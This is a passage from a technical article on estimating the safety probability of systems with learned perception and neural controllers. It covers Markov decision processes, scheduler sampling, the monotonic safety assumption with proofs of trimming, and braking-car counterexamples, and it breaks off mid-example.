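# Using monotonicity to estimate the safety probability of learned controllers and perception

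## The safety probability of a system with learned components

Cars, aircraft and industrial plants increasingly depend on software that is trained from data instead of written by hand. A learned perception component turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as whether there is an obstacle in the road. A learned controller maps that description to an action, such as how hard to brake. Both are usually neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters what it will do in an untested situation. Engineers who must vouch for such a system therefore often ask for its safety probability, which is the chance that a run of the system never enters an unsafe state within the period considered.

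Computing the safety probability means covering every situation the system might meet, and there are soon too many to analyze. Monotonicity can reduce the number of cases. One quantity is monotone in another if it moves in only one direction as the other grows. The probability of staying safe often looks monotone, since it seems to drop as a car goes faster, as fog thickens, or as the detector misses more. If it is monotone, analyzing the fastest car in the thickest fog gives a lower bound for all the milder cases, and a verifier can skip them. If it is not, a skipped case may be less safe than that bound, and the analysis would not detect it.

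Most of the direct evidence for this shortcut comes from systems with learned perception and a hand-written controller. Claims about neural controllers extrapolate from that evidence.

### The closed loop

A controller acts on the world, the action changes what the sensors pick up next, and the new reading shapes the next action. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write this closed loop as four equations:

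```
x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))     plant
y(t)   = g(x(t), v(t))     sensor
z(t)   = h(y(t))           perception
u(t)   = c(z(t))           controller
```

Here x is the physical state (position, speed), u the control command, y the raw observation, such as a camera image, and v random noise in the sensing. The perception output z is 1 for a detected obstacle and 0 otherwise. In their system, the perception h is a neural network and the controller c is a short hand-written rule. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the other arrangement, in which the controller is the network and receives the true state plus a random error. The network computes its action from this perturbed state, but the system's next state depends on that action and the true state.

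Because the system behaves randomly, two runs from the same start can end differently. The safety probability depends on that start and on the length of the period. Lengthening the period cannot raise it, since a run that stays safe for a hundred steps has also stayed safe for the first fifty. This is the only monotonicity that follows from the definition alone, and any other needs a separate argument. Under constant noise, the guaranteed lower bound may fall to zero over an infinite run, so Zhi and colleagues also compute bounds for a fixed number of steps.

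### A car and a stationary obstacle

The running example is a car that drives straight at an obstacle. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, describe its motion with two equations, in which d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking command and τ the length of a time step:

```
d[t] = d[t−τ] − τ · v[t−τ]
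v[t] = v[t−τ] − τ · b[t−τ]
```

An emergency-braking rule chooses b from two measures. Time to collide is d/v, the seconds left at the present speed. The warning index compares the distance with the room the car needs for stopping:

```
WI = (d − d_br) / (v · T_h),     d_br = v² / (2 · a_max)
```

where a_max is the strongest deceleration the brakes can deliver and T_h is a driver's average reaction time, 2 seconds. (The full formula also has a system delay, which the model neglects, and a friction factor, which it sets to 1.) At 20 m/s, with brakes good for 10 m/s², the car needs 20 m to stop, so at a distance of 60 m the index is 1 and the time to collide is 3 seconds.

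Each measure has a fixed threshold. The car does not brake while both measures are above their thresholds, brakes lightly when one is at or below its threshold, and brakes at full power when both are. These rules apply only when the obstacle is detected; otherwise the car continues at constant speed. YOLOv3, a neural network that finds objects in images, supplies the raw detections, and a filter passes a detection to the brakes only if at least two of the last three raw readings were positive. A run is safe if the distance stays above 5 m throughout. Every run is finite because the car always either stops or hits the obstacle, so no time period has to be chosen.

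YOLOv3 itself is far too large to analyse inside such a model. A perception model takes its place, a probabilistic stand-in that gives the chance of a detection at each distance and after each recent history of readings. In their 2025 paper Cleaveland and colleagues repeat the set-up with a newer detector, YOLO11, and also with an artificial one whose chance of detecting the obstacle from x metres away is

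```
p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1 · (x − 35)))
```

which is about 0.12 at 55 m, one half at 35 m and 0.88 at 15 m.

With that curve, a simplified version of the example can be worked out by hand. The time step is one second, there is no filter, and any detection triggers braking at 10 m/s². The car starts 26 m away at 10 m/s, and the first reading succeeds with probability 0.711. Because the position equation uses the old speed, the car moves to 16 m whether or not the reading succeeds. If it succeeds, the car stops there. Otherwise the car is still moving at 10 m/s, and a second reading succeeds with probability 0.870. The car then moves to 6 m. If the second reading succeeded, it stops there with a metre to spare. If not, it will hit the obstacle a second later whatever the detector reports. The run fails only if both readings fail, so the safety probability is 1 − 0.289 × 0.130, or 0.962.

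### Markov chains, choices and schedulers

The system in the last paragraph is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives the general method for calculating the probability of failure within k steps. This probability is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe state with no steps left. Otherwise, it is the average of the next states' failure probabilities with k − 1 steps left, weighted by the probability of moving to each state. The safety probability is one minus the failure probability.

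Often, though, the modeller cannot put a probability on what happens next. Suppose the paper version of the braking model leaves open whether the car ends its first second at 16 m or at 15 m. After a missed first reading, a car at 16 m still has a useful second reading, while a car at 15 m will roll to 5 m and violate the safety condition regardless. A probabilistic automaton is a finite model that contains both random steps with known probabilities and choices that the model leaves unresolved. (A Markov decision process is nearly the same, and the literature uses the two interchangeably.) A scheduler is a rule that settles every unresolved choice. This example has two schedulers. The one that picks 16 m gives a safety probability of 0.962, and the one that picks 15 m gives 0.711.

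The minimum safety probability is the lowest value over all schedulers, here 0.711. As long as the automaton contains every behaviour of the real system, this is a conservative estimate, meaning that it does not exceed the true safety probability. Taking the minimum requires no assumption about how likely each position is, whereas averaging the two values would assume that the positions are equally likely, which the model does not justify.

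Probabilistic model checking computes such values on a finite model, either exactly or numerically, usually with PRISM or Storm. If a trained controller determines every choice in the model, the result is a Markov chain. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains this reduction and then passes the chains to Storm, which can build only the parts relevant to the property being checked.

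### Where the choices come from

Distance and speed are continuous, but a model checker needs finitely many states. The standard solution is an abstraction, a finite model that groups continuous states into cells. For example, the cells might be 5 m wide in distance and 2 m/s wide in speed. If a car starts in the cell from 20 to 25 m and from 8 to 10 m/s and brakes lightly at 3 m/s², then after a one-second step it is between 10 and 17 m away, at a speed between 5 and 7 m/s. That region overlaps two distance cells and two speed cells, so the car could be in any of four cells next.

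The real car goes to exactly one of the possible next cells, but the model doesn't keep the car's position within its current cell and has no probabilities for where it goes next. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore include a transition from one cell to another whenever at least one point in the first leads into the second, and let the scheduler choose among these transitions. The resulting model includes every behaviour of the real car, along with some that the real car cannot show. For example, the scheduler may choose the cell most likely to lead to a crash at every step, even when no single trajectory runs through all those cells.

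The number of schedulers grows quickly with the number of states that offer a choice. Three choices in each of ten states give 3^10 = 59,049 schedulers, and an eleventh such state triples that number. Even the models that Cleaveland and colleagues deliberately kept small had thousands of schedulers. A car 9 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.2 m/s gave 11,664, and a single water tank with a controlled inflow gave 1,024.

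A model checker can avoid listing every scheduler by working backwards from the end of the run and keeping the worst option in each state. The amount of computation then depends on the number of states and transitions rather than the number of schedulers. It is still large when every cell leads to several others and each of those has to be explored together with the detector's recent history.

The multiplication of schedulers directly affects scheduler sampling, a statistical method that needs less computation. It draws n schedulers at random, estimates the safety probability under each by simulating runs, and returns the lowest estimate. Apart from simulation error, this result is never below the true minimum, and it overestimates safety whenever the sample misses the worst scheduler. If just one of the 59,049 schedulers attains the minimum, a sample of ten includes it about once in 5,900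 attempts. More draws improve the odds, and in the limit the method finds the minimum, but each draw needs its own batch of simulations.

Besides the cells, the probabilities themselves are uncertain, because detection rates are estimated from finite samples and a modeller can often defend only an interval. An interval Markov decision process is a model with unresolved choices whose transition probabilities may each lie anywhere in a given interval. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2022) explains that choosing a scheduler still leaves infinitely many Markov chains, and that an adversary then picks a permissible probability distribution in each state. In the paper version of the braking model, if the first detection probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second is between 0.8 and 0.9, the most favourable pair gives a safety probability of 0.98. The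 least favourable pair gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, which is the value a cautious verifier reports.

### Checking a neural controller without assuming monotonicity

When the controller is a neural network, its output is one of the unresolved choices, because the network may brake in some states of a cell and not in others. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) showed how to bound the failure probability even with these choices unresolved, for networks that warn pilots of a collision.

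The networks are loosely inspired by ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that relies on a large table of precomputed advice. A network that approximates the table needs a thousandth of the storage. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units and takes four inputs: the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the vertical speeds of both, and the time until they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It scores nine possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong climb or descent. The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

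The method first cuts the input space into cells and runs a network verification tool on each. Such a tool proves which outputs a network can produce anywhere in a whole region of inputs. If a cell admits more than one advisory, the algorithm splits it and tries again, down to a minimum size. Cells that still admit several advisories keep them all as choices. The failure probability P of a cell c then follows from

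```
P(c) = max over possible advisories a of  Σᵢ pᵢ · (max of P(c′) over the cells c′ that outcome i can reach)
```

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random outcome, such as a particular acceleration of the other aircraft. Both maxima are pessimistic. The first treats the most dangerous advisory in the cell as if the network issued it everywhere there, and the second sends every state in the cell to the most dangerous cell within reach. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on slippery ground that moves where it intends 70% of the time, slips in each of the other three directions 10% of the time, and must keep out of a pit. In one of their steps a landing region overlaps cells whose probabilities of ending in the pit run from 0.03 to 0.13, and the calculation charges 0.13 for the whole region.

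Pessimism of this kind compounds from step to step, and only smaller cells reduce it. On a simplified version of the aircraft problem, with the other aircraft descending at a fixed 90 feet per second, the bound went from useless to informative as the algorithm split more cells:

| Where the algorithm splits cells | Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network could issue several advisories | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
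| Also where the failure probabilities of reachable cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the possible advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

A uniform grid at the finest size would have needed 236 million cells. The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the bound was 0.0473 with both aircraft in level flight and 0.0605 over all states. Katz and colleagues compared the bound with simulation in one slice of the problem, where it was never below the simulated frequency and stayed close to it. The guarantee depends on a model of how aircraft respond, in which the pilot's aircraft accelerates against the advisory 20% of the time.

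This procedure does not assume that any state is safer than another. It finds the most dangerous reachable cell by computing failure probabilities and taking the highest. Assuming monotonicity would identify that cell in advance, so the verifier could skip the others. The procedure took ten days on a four-input network, which gives a fair idea of how much computing time the assumption might save. It also shows that small problems, at least, can be verified without the assumption. In the worst case, however, computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a controller that takes camera images is impractical to verify this way. This is why the braking studies replace the image-processing network with a perception model before they check anything.

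Bacci and Parker take a similar approach in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which covers controllers whose actions sometimes fail to execute. They turn the controller's continuous behaviour into a finite Markov decision process whose maximum failure probability is an upper bound on the real one. Their 2022 paper extends this to controllers that choose their actions at random. Two states in the same cell can then have quite different probabilities for the same action, so Bacci and Parker label each transition with an interval of probabilities. They prove that the worst case over both choices and intervals is still an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

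Zhi and colleagues use a barrier certificate instead of a finite transition model, which they say grows with every step. They cite an analysis that took up to 50 minutes for seven steps. A barrier certificate is a function B on the states that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. A gambler who starts with 0.1 and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 1. By the same reasoning, a system that starts in state s stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(s). Zhi and colleagues train a second neural network to find a suitable B, and must then prove that it meets the conditions everywhere.

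No scalable method is generally accepted yet. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) judge the tools that check a single decision of a network to be the most mature. Methods that check whole runs still fail as the state space grows, and they lack standard benchmarks. Controllers with memory are even harder to verify because existing ways of turning them into finite models scale exponentially with the size of the network's internal state, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Model checking has also been applied to other kinds of network. For example, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) extracts Markov chains from networks that generate sequences one element at a time.

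### Three different claims of monotonicity

The claims "less safe at higher speed", "less safe with a worse detector" and "less safe in thicker fog" concern different variables, and a proof of one does not carry over to the others.

Speed and distance are part of the starting state, and Cleaveland and colleagues assume that, with the same detector and braking rule, a car that starts further away or slower is at least as safe. In the paper version of the model, starting at 25 m instead of 26 m cuts the safety probability from 0.962 to 0.731, because the second reading then comes too late. Where a cell leads to several next cells, the verifier can use an ordering of states to delete the choices that lead to safer ones, a step known as trimming.

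Changing the detector's quality changes a transition probability in the model and leaves the initial state the same. If p and q are the chances that the first and second readings succeed, the paper version has a safety probability of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which never falls as p or q increases. Formulas of this kind come from parametric Markov chains, whose transition probabilities contain unknowns. A verifier who knows that safety rises with p can use the lowest plausible value of p and ignore the rest of the interval.

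Fog density is a perturbation parameter, a number that sets how strongly the system or its input is disturbed. Zhi and colleagues use another, the radius r of the random error they add to each component of the state before the controller receives it. On a control benchmark called Tora, they counted no failures in simulation at r = 0.02 and 1,113 at r = 0.04. This is consistent with failures increasing with r, but it doesn't show whether they increase steadily between those values. A perturbation parameter may change many transition probabilities at once, possibly in different directions. If fog lowers both p and q, the formula above guarantees a lower safety probability. A disturbance that makes the detector fire at random could raise p and q, which would make the car less likely to hit this obstacle but would also make it brake unnecessarily on an empty road. To determine how a perturbation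 affects safety, a verifier therefore also needs to know how it changes the detector's probabilities, which can only be learned by measurement.

In the paper version of the braking model, one of the first two claims holds without the other. The safety probability is one minus the product of the chances of missing, so it rises with every detection probability. However, it is 0.957 when the car starts at 40 m, slightly less than the 0.962 from 26 m. The car starting at 40 m gets three useful readings instead of two, but the last is at 20 m instead of 16 m, and the first, at 40 m, succeeds only 38% of the time.

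For a neural controller, the second claim is hard even to state. Detecting a real obstacle more often helps the system avoid it, so a higher detection probability is safer. But a higher probability that a network chooses "climb" may be safer or more dangerous, because climbing saves the aircraft in some encounters and endangers it in others.

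## Ordering states by safety and removing choices

After one second of light braking, the car in the running example could be in any of four cells, and a conservative verifier has to account for all of them. One cell, the nearest and fastest, looks more dangerous than the others. Cleaveland and colleagues let an engineer express such judgements as an ordering of the states, then use that ordering to delete choices from the model before analysing it. They prove that if the ordering is correct, the deletions do not change the minimum safety probability.

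### The monotonic safety assumption

The monotonic safety assumption is a partial order on the states of a probabilistic automaton, which means a ranking that may leave some pairs of states unranked. Write s₁ ≥ s₂ if s₁ ranks at or above s₂, and P(σ, s) for the safety probability of a run that starts in state s while scheduler σ settles every choice. The assumption comes in two versions, one for model checking and one for scheduler sampling:

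```
Model checking:      if s₁ ≥ s₂, then P(σ, s₁) ≥ P(σ, s₂) for every minimising scheduler σ
Scheduler sampling:  if s₁ ≥ s₂, then P(σ, s₁) ≥ P(σ, s₂) for every scheduler σ
```

A minimising scheduler attains the minimum safety probability from the model's initial state. A model checker reports only that minimum, so the ranking of states by safety has to be correct only under minimising schedulers. Scheduler sampling needs the ranking to be correct under every scheduler, because it may draw any of them and return that scheduler's safety probability.

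For example, suppose the initial state leads to either s₁ or s₂, each of which offers one further choice. The safety probability is then 0.6 or 0.8 from s₁, and 0.5 or 0.9 from s₂. Every minimising scheduler goes to s₂ and takes 0.5 there, so s₁ is the safer state under all of them. A model checker can therefore delete the step to s₁ and still find the minimum of 0.5. But for sampling with a single draw, the deletion raises the chance of returning the over-optimistic 0.9 from a quarter to a half. The sampling version of the assumption rules this case out, because s₁ is less safe than s₂ under a scheduler that takes 0.6 from s₁ and 0.9 from s₂.

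### Finding an order

For the braking car, Cleaveland and colleagues use two orders. The distance order ranks a state higher if the car is further away at the same speed, and the speed order ranks it higher if the car is slower at the same distance. An engineer may combine orders that do not contradict one another. Together, these two rank one state above another if the car is no nearer and no faster. A car at 20 m and 6 m/s therefore ranks above one at 15 m and 8 m/s. A car at 20 m and 8 m/s and one at 15 m and 6 m/s stay unranked, because the first is further away but the second is slower.

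Someone who knows the system has to supply the order, and the safety requirement can suggest candidates. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, gives each run a robustness, the margin by which it meets or misses the requirement. If a car must stay more than 5 m from an obstacle, the robustness is the smallest distance during the run minus 5 m. A car that gets no closer than 12 m has a robustness of 7 m, and one that gets as close as 3 m has a robustness of −2 m. A state with a larger margin may well have a better chance of staying safe later, which suggests ordering states by distance from the obstacle.

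The same reasoning gives an order for the second test system, a set of water tanks. The tanks drain steadily while a controller refills one at a time, using a perception component's noisy readings of the water levels. The system is safe if no tank runs empty or overflows within a fixed number of steps. In a tank that holds 100 units, the margin at level w is the smaller of w and 100 − w, which is largest at 50. The order therefore ranks levels higher the nearer they are to the middle, but only compares levels in the same half of the tank. For example, 40 ranks above 30 and 60 ranks above 80, but the order doesn't compare 40 with 80, even though 40 has twice the margin.

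The requirement does not mention speed, so the speed order comes from a different argument. Cleaveland and colleagues noticed that a faster car loses more distance in the next step. From 30 m, a car at 12 m/s is at 18 m a second later, and a car at 10 m/s is at 20 m. If the nearer position is less safe, the higher speed should be too. This is a reason to try the order but does not prove that it holds, because the two cars may also brake differently.

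### Trimming a cell with several successors

Trimming works on one state at a time. If a state has a choice between steps to s₁ and s₂, and s₁ ≥ s₂, the verifier deletes the step to s₁, the safer option, because the minimum safety probability depends on the worst option.

In the earlier example, one second of light braking from the cell at 20–25 m and 8–10 m/s can lead to four cells, which combine a distance of 10–15 m or 15–20 m with a speed of 4–6 m/s or 6–8 m/s. The cell at 10–15 m and 6–8 m/s is both the nearest and the fastest, so it ranks below the others in safety. Trimming therefore deletes the steps to the other three, which leaves the scheduler no choice in this cell. If trimming leaves a single step in every cell, only one scheduler remains.

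The braking equations make this outcome common. If all states in a cell brake equally hard, the one with the smallest distance and the highest speed ends up nearest the obstacle and at least as fast as any other. The cell it lands in therefore ranks below all the other next cells.

Where a braking threshold runs through the cell, a choice may remain. Suppose the warning index is below its threshold everywhere in the same cell, and the threshold for time to collide is 3 seconds. A car with 3 seconds or less brakes at 10 m/s² and stops within the second, between 10 and 17 m from the obstacle. Only a car that is beyond 24 m and slower than 8.4 m/s has more time than that. It brakes lightly and is still doing about 5 m/s at 16 to 17 m. The three possible next cells are:

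| Next cell | Ranked above | Trimming for model checking |
|---|---|---|
| 15–20 m, 0–2 m/s | both other cells | deletes the step |
| 10–15 m, 0–2 m/s | neither | keeps the step |
| 15–20 m, 4–6 m/s | neither | keeps the step |

The distance and speed orders do not rank a near, slow car against a distant, faster one, even though the car that has stopped is intuitively safer than the one still rolling. An engineer would need a further assumption to remove this choice as well.

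Cleaveland and colleagues trim the model of the controller and the car before they combine it with the perception model. Only the detector is random in their model. In the combined model, a state also includes the detector's recent readings, and deleting a step from the car's part removes it for every possible set of those readings. The ranking of two cells therefore has to hold whatever the detector's past readings were.

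### Why the minimum stays the same

The proof by Cleaveland and colleagues exchanges one scheduler for another. It first splits the runs into those that avoid a given state s and those that pass through it:

```
P(σ) = Pr(safe and never in s) + Pr(reaches s) · P(σ, s)
```

Here P(σ) is the safety probability from the initial state, and both probabilities on the right are also taken under σ. The product is valid because no run leaves an unsafe state, so a run that reaches s has been safe until then. Its probability of staying safe from there depends only on s.

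Suppose trimming deletes the step from s to s₁ because s₁ ≥ s₂. Let σ be a minimising scheduler that takes the deleted step, and let σ′ be identical except that it goes from s to s₂.

1. The two schedulers differ only in s, so they give the same probability of staying safe without visiting s, and the same probability of reaching s.
2. No run can return to s, because every run is finite. After the step to s₂ the two schedulers therefore behave identically, and P(σ′, s₂) = P(σ, s₂).
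3. By the assumption, P(σ, s₁) ≥ P(σ, s₂). Since σ goes from s to s₁ and σ′ goes from s to s₂, it follows that P(σ, s) ≥ P(σ′, s).
4. Putting this into the formula gives P(σ) ≥ P(σ′). No scheduler can do worse than σ, so the two are equal and σ′ is a minimising scheduler too.

The trimmed model still contains σ′, so trimming has not raised the minimum. It cannot have lowered the minimum either, because it adds no schedulers.

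A shorter argument uses values instead of schedulers. Let V(s) be the minimum safety probability from s. In a state that offers a choice between definite next states,

```
V(s) = min( V(s₁), V(s₂), … )
```

If V(s₁) ≥ V(s₂), then removing V(s₁) from the list leaves the minimum unchanged. In the paper version of the braking model, after a missed first reading the car is either at 16 m, where its safety probability is 0.870, or at 15 m, where it is 0. The minimum is 0 whether or not the list includes 0.870, so the minimum for the whole run stays at 0.711.

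This argument needs only V(s₁) ≥ V(s₂), which follows from the assumption. Working backwards from the end of the run produces a scheduler that makes the worst choice in every state. The assumption applies to this scheduler because it is a minimising scheduler. Under it, the safety probabilities from s₁ and s₂ are V(s₁) and V(s₂).

The assumption is stronger than the proof requires, because a minimising scheduler may do anything in states that its runs never reach. Suppose the initial state leads either to s₁, where the safety probability is always 0.5, or to s₂, where the scheduler can choose between 0.5 and 0.9. A scheduler that goes to s₁ is minimising even if it would have chosen 0.9 in s₂, and under that scheduler s₁ is less safe than s₂. The ranking s₁ ≥ s₂ therefore violates the definition, although deleting the step to s₁ would be harmless. Comparing the values V is a better way to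 check an order.

Cleaveland and colleagues state without proof that the result extends to trimming every state of the model. The shorter argument proves this when applied to the states in order from the end of the run backwards. The final states have nothing to trim. At any earlier state, trimming has not changed the values of the next states, so the minimum stays the same if every deleted option has a remaining option ranked at or below it. Such an option always exists. Two different states in a partial order cannot each rank at or above the other, so moving down the ranking never returns to an earlier option. It ends at an option with nothing below it, which trimming keeps. Repeating this step back to the initial state shows that its value is unchanged too.

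The theorem compares the trimmed model only with the untrimmed one, so it does not show how either compares with a real car. Trimming with a correct order keeps a conservative estimate conservative, but it cannot correct an estimate that was already too high. If the detection rate in the perception model is higher than the detector's real rate, the safety estimate may be too high with or without trimming.

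### Trimming for scheduler sampling

The trimming rule is also stricter for scheduler sampling. The verifier may trim a state only if one of the next states ranks below all the others, and it then keeps only the step to that state. When the car brakes lightly throughout the cell, both rules leave the same single step. In the cell with the braking threshold, the sampling rule deletes nothing because no next cell ranks below both of the others.

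Without this restriction, trimming could make sampling less cautious. Suppose the next states have safety probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.99, and the order ranks the 0.6 state above the 0.5 state but doesn't compare either with the 0.99 state. Deleting the step to the 0.6 state would not change the minimum, but a single random draw would then return 0.99 with a probability of a half instead of a third.

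When a lowest-ranked state exists, Cleaveland and colleagues prove a guarantee by pairing schedulers. Suppose s has k possible next states and the last of them, s_k, ranks lowest. Changing a random scheduler σ of the untrimmed model so that it goes from s to s_k gives a scheduler σ′ of the trimmed model. Exactly k schedulers of the untrimmed model lead to each σ′, so if every σ is equally likely, every σ′ is too. The formula that splits the runs, together with the assumption, gives P(σ) ≥ P(σ′) for each pair. This step needs the stronger version of the assumption because σ can be any scheduler. If the verifier draws n pairs, the lowest P(σ) is at least as high as the lowest P(σ′).

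A verifier would not draw the schedulers in pairs, so the theorem states that the result of sampling the untrimmed model stochastically dominates the result of sampling the trimmed model with the same number of draws. This means that, for any threshold, the untrimmed result is at least as likely as the trimmed result to exceed it. In the paper version of the braking model, three draws from the untrimmed model return 0.962 if all three pick the position at 16 m, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise they return 0.711. The trimmed model has only one scheduler and always returns 0.711. The chance of a result above 0.9 is therefore one in eight without trimming and zero with it.

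Stochastic dominance is a weaker guarantee than the one for model checking. Sampling the trimmed model can still miss the worst of the remaining schedulers and overestimate safety. But the trimmed model has the same minimum safety probability as the untrimmed one, because an order that holds under every scheduler also holds under the minimising ones. Apart from simulation error, the trimmed result never falls below that minimum and tends to be closer to it than the untrimmed result. Fewer schedulers also remain to be sampled, so fewer draws may be enough.

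The guarantee is easier to extend to the whole model than the one for model checking. Every scheduler of a trimmed model is also a scheduler of the original, so the assumption still holds after each deletion. Stochastic dominance is transitive, so it also carries over from one trimming to the next.

### Conditions of the proofs

Both theorems require every run to be finite. The braking model meets this condition, and so does the water-tank model, which ends after a fixed number of steps. In a model with loops, trimming can make the system look much safer than it is, even if the order satisfies the assumption. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor can either cross a road, with a 50% chance of an accident, or enter a waiting area that leads only back to the corridor. The minimising scheduler eventually sends it across the road, so both options have a safety probability of 0.5, and the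 order may rank the road at or above the waiting area. Trimming then deletes the crossing, so the robot moves between the corridor and the waiting area forever, and the minimum safety probability rises from 0.5 to 1. Adding a step counter to each state and ending the run after a fixed number of steps removes the loops but makes the model larger.

Trimming also applies only to steps that lead to one definite state. On an icy road, a braking command might leave the car at 16 m with probability 0.8 and at 12 m with probability 0.2. An order on states does not determine whether this is better or worse than being at 15 m for certain. Cleaveland and colleagues leave trimming such random steps to future work. This does not affect their braking model, because its only random steps are the detector's readings.

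The restriction would matter more for the neural networks that Katz and colleagues verified, which warn pilots of collisions. Each advisory leads at random to one of several accelerations, so trimming could not remove a choice between advisories. It could in principle remove the choice among the cells that a given acceleration can reach, but an engineer would first have to rank encounters between two aircraft by safety.

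The most serious limitation is that the procedure doesn't check whether the assumed order is correct. In *Scalable and Risk-Aware Verification of Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cleaveland (2024) describes the approach as using engineering intuitions to reduce complexity "while preserving conservatism", but it is conservative only if those intuitions are right. They can be wrong. In the paper version, for example, the car turned out to be slightly safer from 26 m than from 40 m. If s₁ is actually less safe than s₂, trimming removes the worse option and the estimate may rise above the true minimum.

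By the splitting formula, a single wrong deletion raises the minimum by at most V(s₂) − V(s₁) times the probability of reaching s under a scheduler that makes the worst choice in every state. If V(s₁) is 0.90, V(s₂) is 0.93 and the car reaches s in 10% of runs, the error is at most 0.003. But errors from several wrong deletions along the same run can add up. Calculating the bound also requires the values of the untrimmed model, which trimming is supposed to make unnecessary. Cleaveland and colleagues list bounding these errors as future work.

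Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, calculate values of this kind for a different purpose. They keep all the unresolved choices and compute the minimum safety probability over a fixed period for every combination of cell and control command. A monitor looks up the results in a table while the system is running. An engineer with such a table for the untrimmed model could check a safety ordering by comparing entries, but building the table requires the full analysis that trimming avoids. Cleaveland and colleagues warn that this analysis can take a long time and suggest shortening the period.

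The distance and speed orders can be proved without any such calculation if the detector is equally likely to see the obstacle at every distance and the car brakes with the same force whenever it detects the obstacle. Suppose one car starts no nearer and no faster than another, and both get the same sequence of detections. They brake at the same moments and by the same amount until they stop, so the first car is still no nearer and no faster after every step. It therefore stays safe whenever the second one does, and its safety probability is at least as high. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) deals with systems whose dynamics are monotone in this sense. A car that brakes harder as it gets closer is not such a system, because a car that is further away may brake less and end up faster.

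## Counterexamples and exhaustive checks of the ordering

The distance and speed orders can fail when detection depends on distance or the braking force varies. Cleaveland and colleagues show this with two small braking examples, one with a detector that improves at close range and one with two braking strengths. They also give a counterexample for the water tanks, then test the orders on two models small enough for a computer to check every scheduler.

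Both braking examples use a one-second time step and no filter, like the paper version of the braking model. They count a collision at distance zero instead of 5 m. This makes no important difference, because adding 5 m to every distance, including those in the detection curve and the braking rule, gives the same probabilities under the 5 m limit. The three counterexamples contain no choices, so each has only one scheduler. An order that fails in them therefore violates both versions of the monotonic safety assumption.

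### Safer at 13 m than at 14 m

The car travels at 11 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s² whenever it detects the obstacle. The chance of a detection at distance d is

```
p(d) = 1 − ⌈d⌉ / 20
```

where ⌈d⌉ is d rounded up to a whole number of metres. It falls by 5 percentage points with every metre and reaches zero at 20 m.

From 14 m, the first reading succeeds with probability 0.30, and the car moves 11 m closer whatever the result, leaving it 3 m away. If the reading failed, the car is moving at 11 m/s and will crash. If it succeeded, the car is moving at 1 m/s and gets two more useful readings, at 3 m and 2 m, which succeed with probabilities 0.85 and 0.90. Success on either reading stops the car in time. Both fail with probability 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the safety probability is 0.30 × 0.985 = 0.2955.

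From 13 m, the first reading succeeds with probability 0.35 and the car moves to 2 m. It has only one useful reading left, with a success probability of 0.90, so the safety probability is 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315. The car that starts a metre closer loses a spare reading at low speed, but it gains more from the better first reading.

The result depends on how steeply detection falls with distance. As Cleaveland and colleagues point out, the curve 1 − ⌈d⌉/40 makes 14 m the safer start again. But it does so only for this pair of distances, as the same calculation shows for other starting points:

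| Starting distance | Safety, detection reaches zero at 20 m | Safety, detection reaches zero at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0 | 0 |
| 13 m | 0.315 | 0.641 |
| 14 m | 0.2955 | 0.648 |
| 15 m | 0.249 | 0.625 |
| 19 m | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| 23 m | 0 | 0.425 |
| 24 m | 0.315 | 0.785 |

Between 13 and 23 m, the car crashes unless the first reading succeeds, because by the second reading it is too close to stop from 11 m/s. Once the car has room for a few readings at 1 m/s, extra distance barely improves its chances after a detection but still makes the first reading less likely to succeed. The probability of safety therefore falls with distance under both curves until 24 m, where the second reading comes early enough to help.

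The long time step is partly responsible. With many readings a second, a car that started at 14 m would soon pass through 13 m at 11 m/s or slower, so it would be roughly as safe as a car that started there, or safer. With one reading a second, it travels from 14 m to 3 m between readings and never gets the better reading at 13 m.

### Safer at 9 m/s than at 8 m/s

In the speed example, every reading succeeds with probability p at every distance. The car starts at 20 m. It brakes at 3 m/s² if it detects the obstacle from more than 11 m away, and at 10 m/s² if it detects the obstacle from 11 m or less.

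At 9 m/s, the car moves to exactly 11 m, where hard braking begins. Its speed there is 6 m/s if the first reading succeeded and 9 m/s if it failed. If the second reading succeeds, the car stops within a second, at 5 m or 2 m respectively. If the second reading fails, the car crashes. The first reading doesn't affect whether the car crashes, so the safety probability is p.

At 8 m/s the car moves only to 12 m, so its second reading can still trigger only light braking. What happens next depends on both readings:

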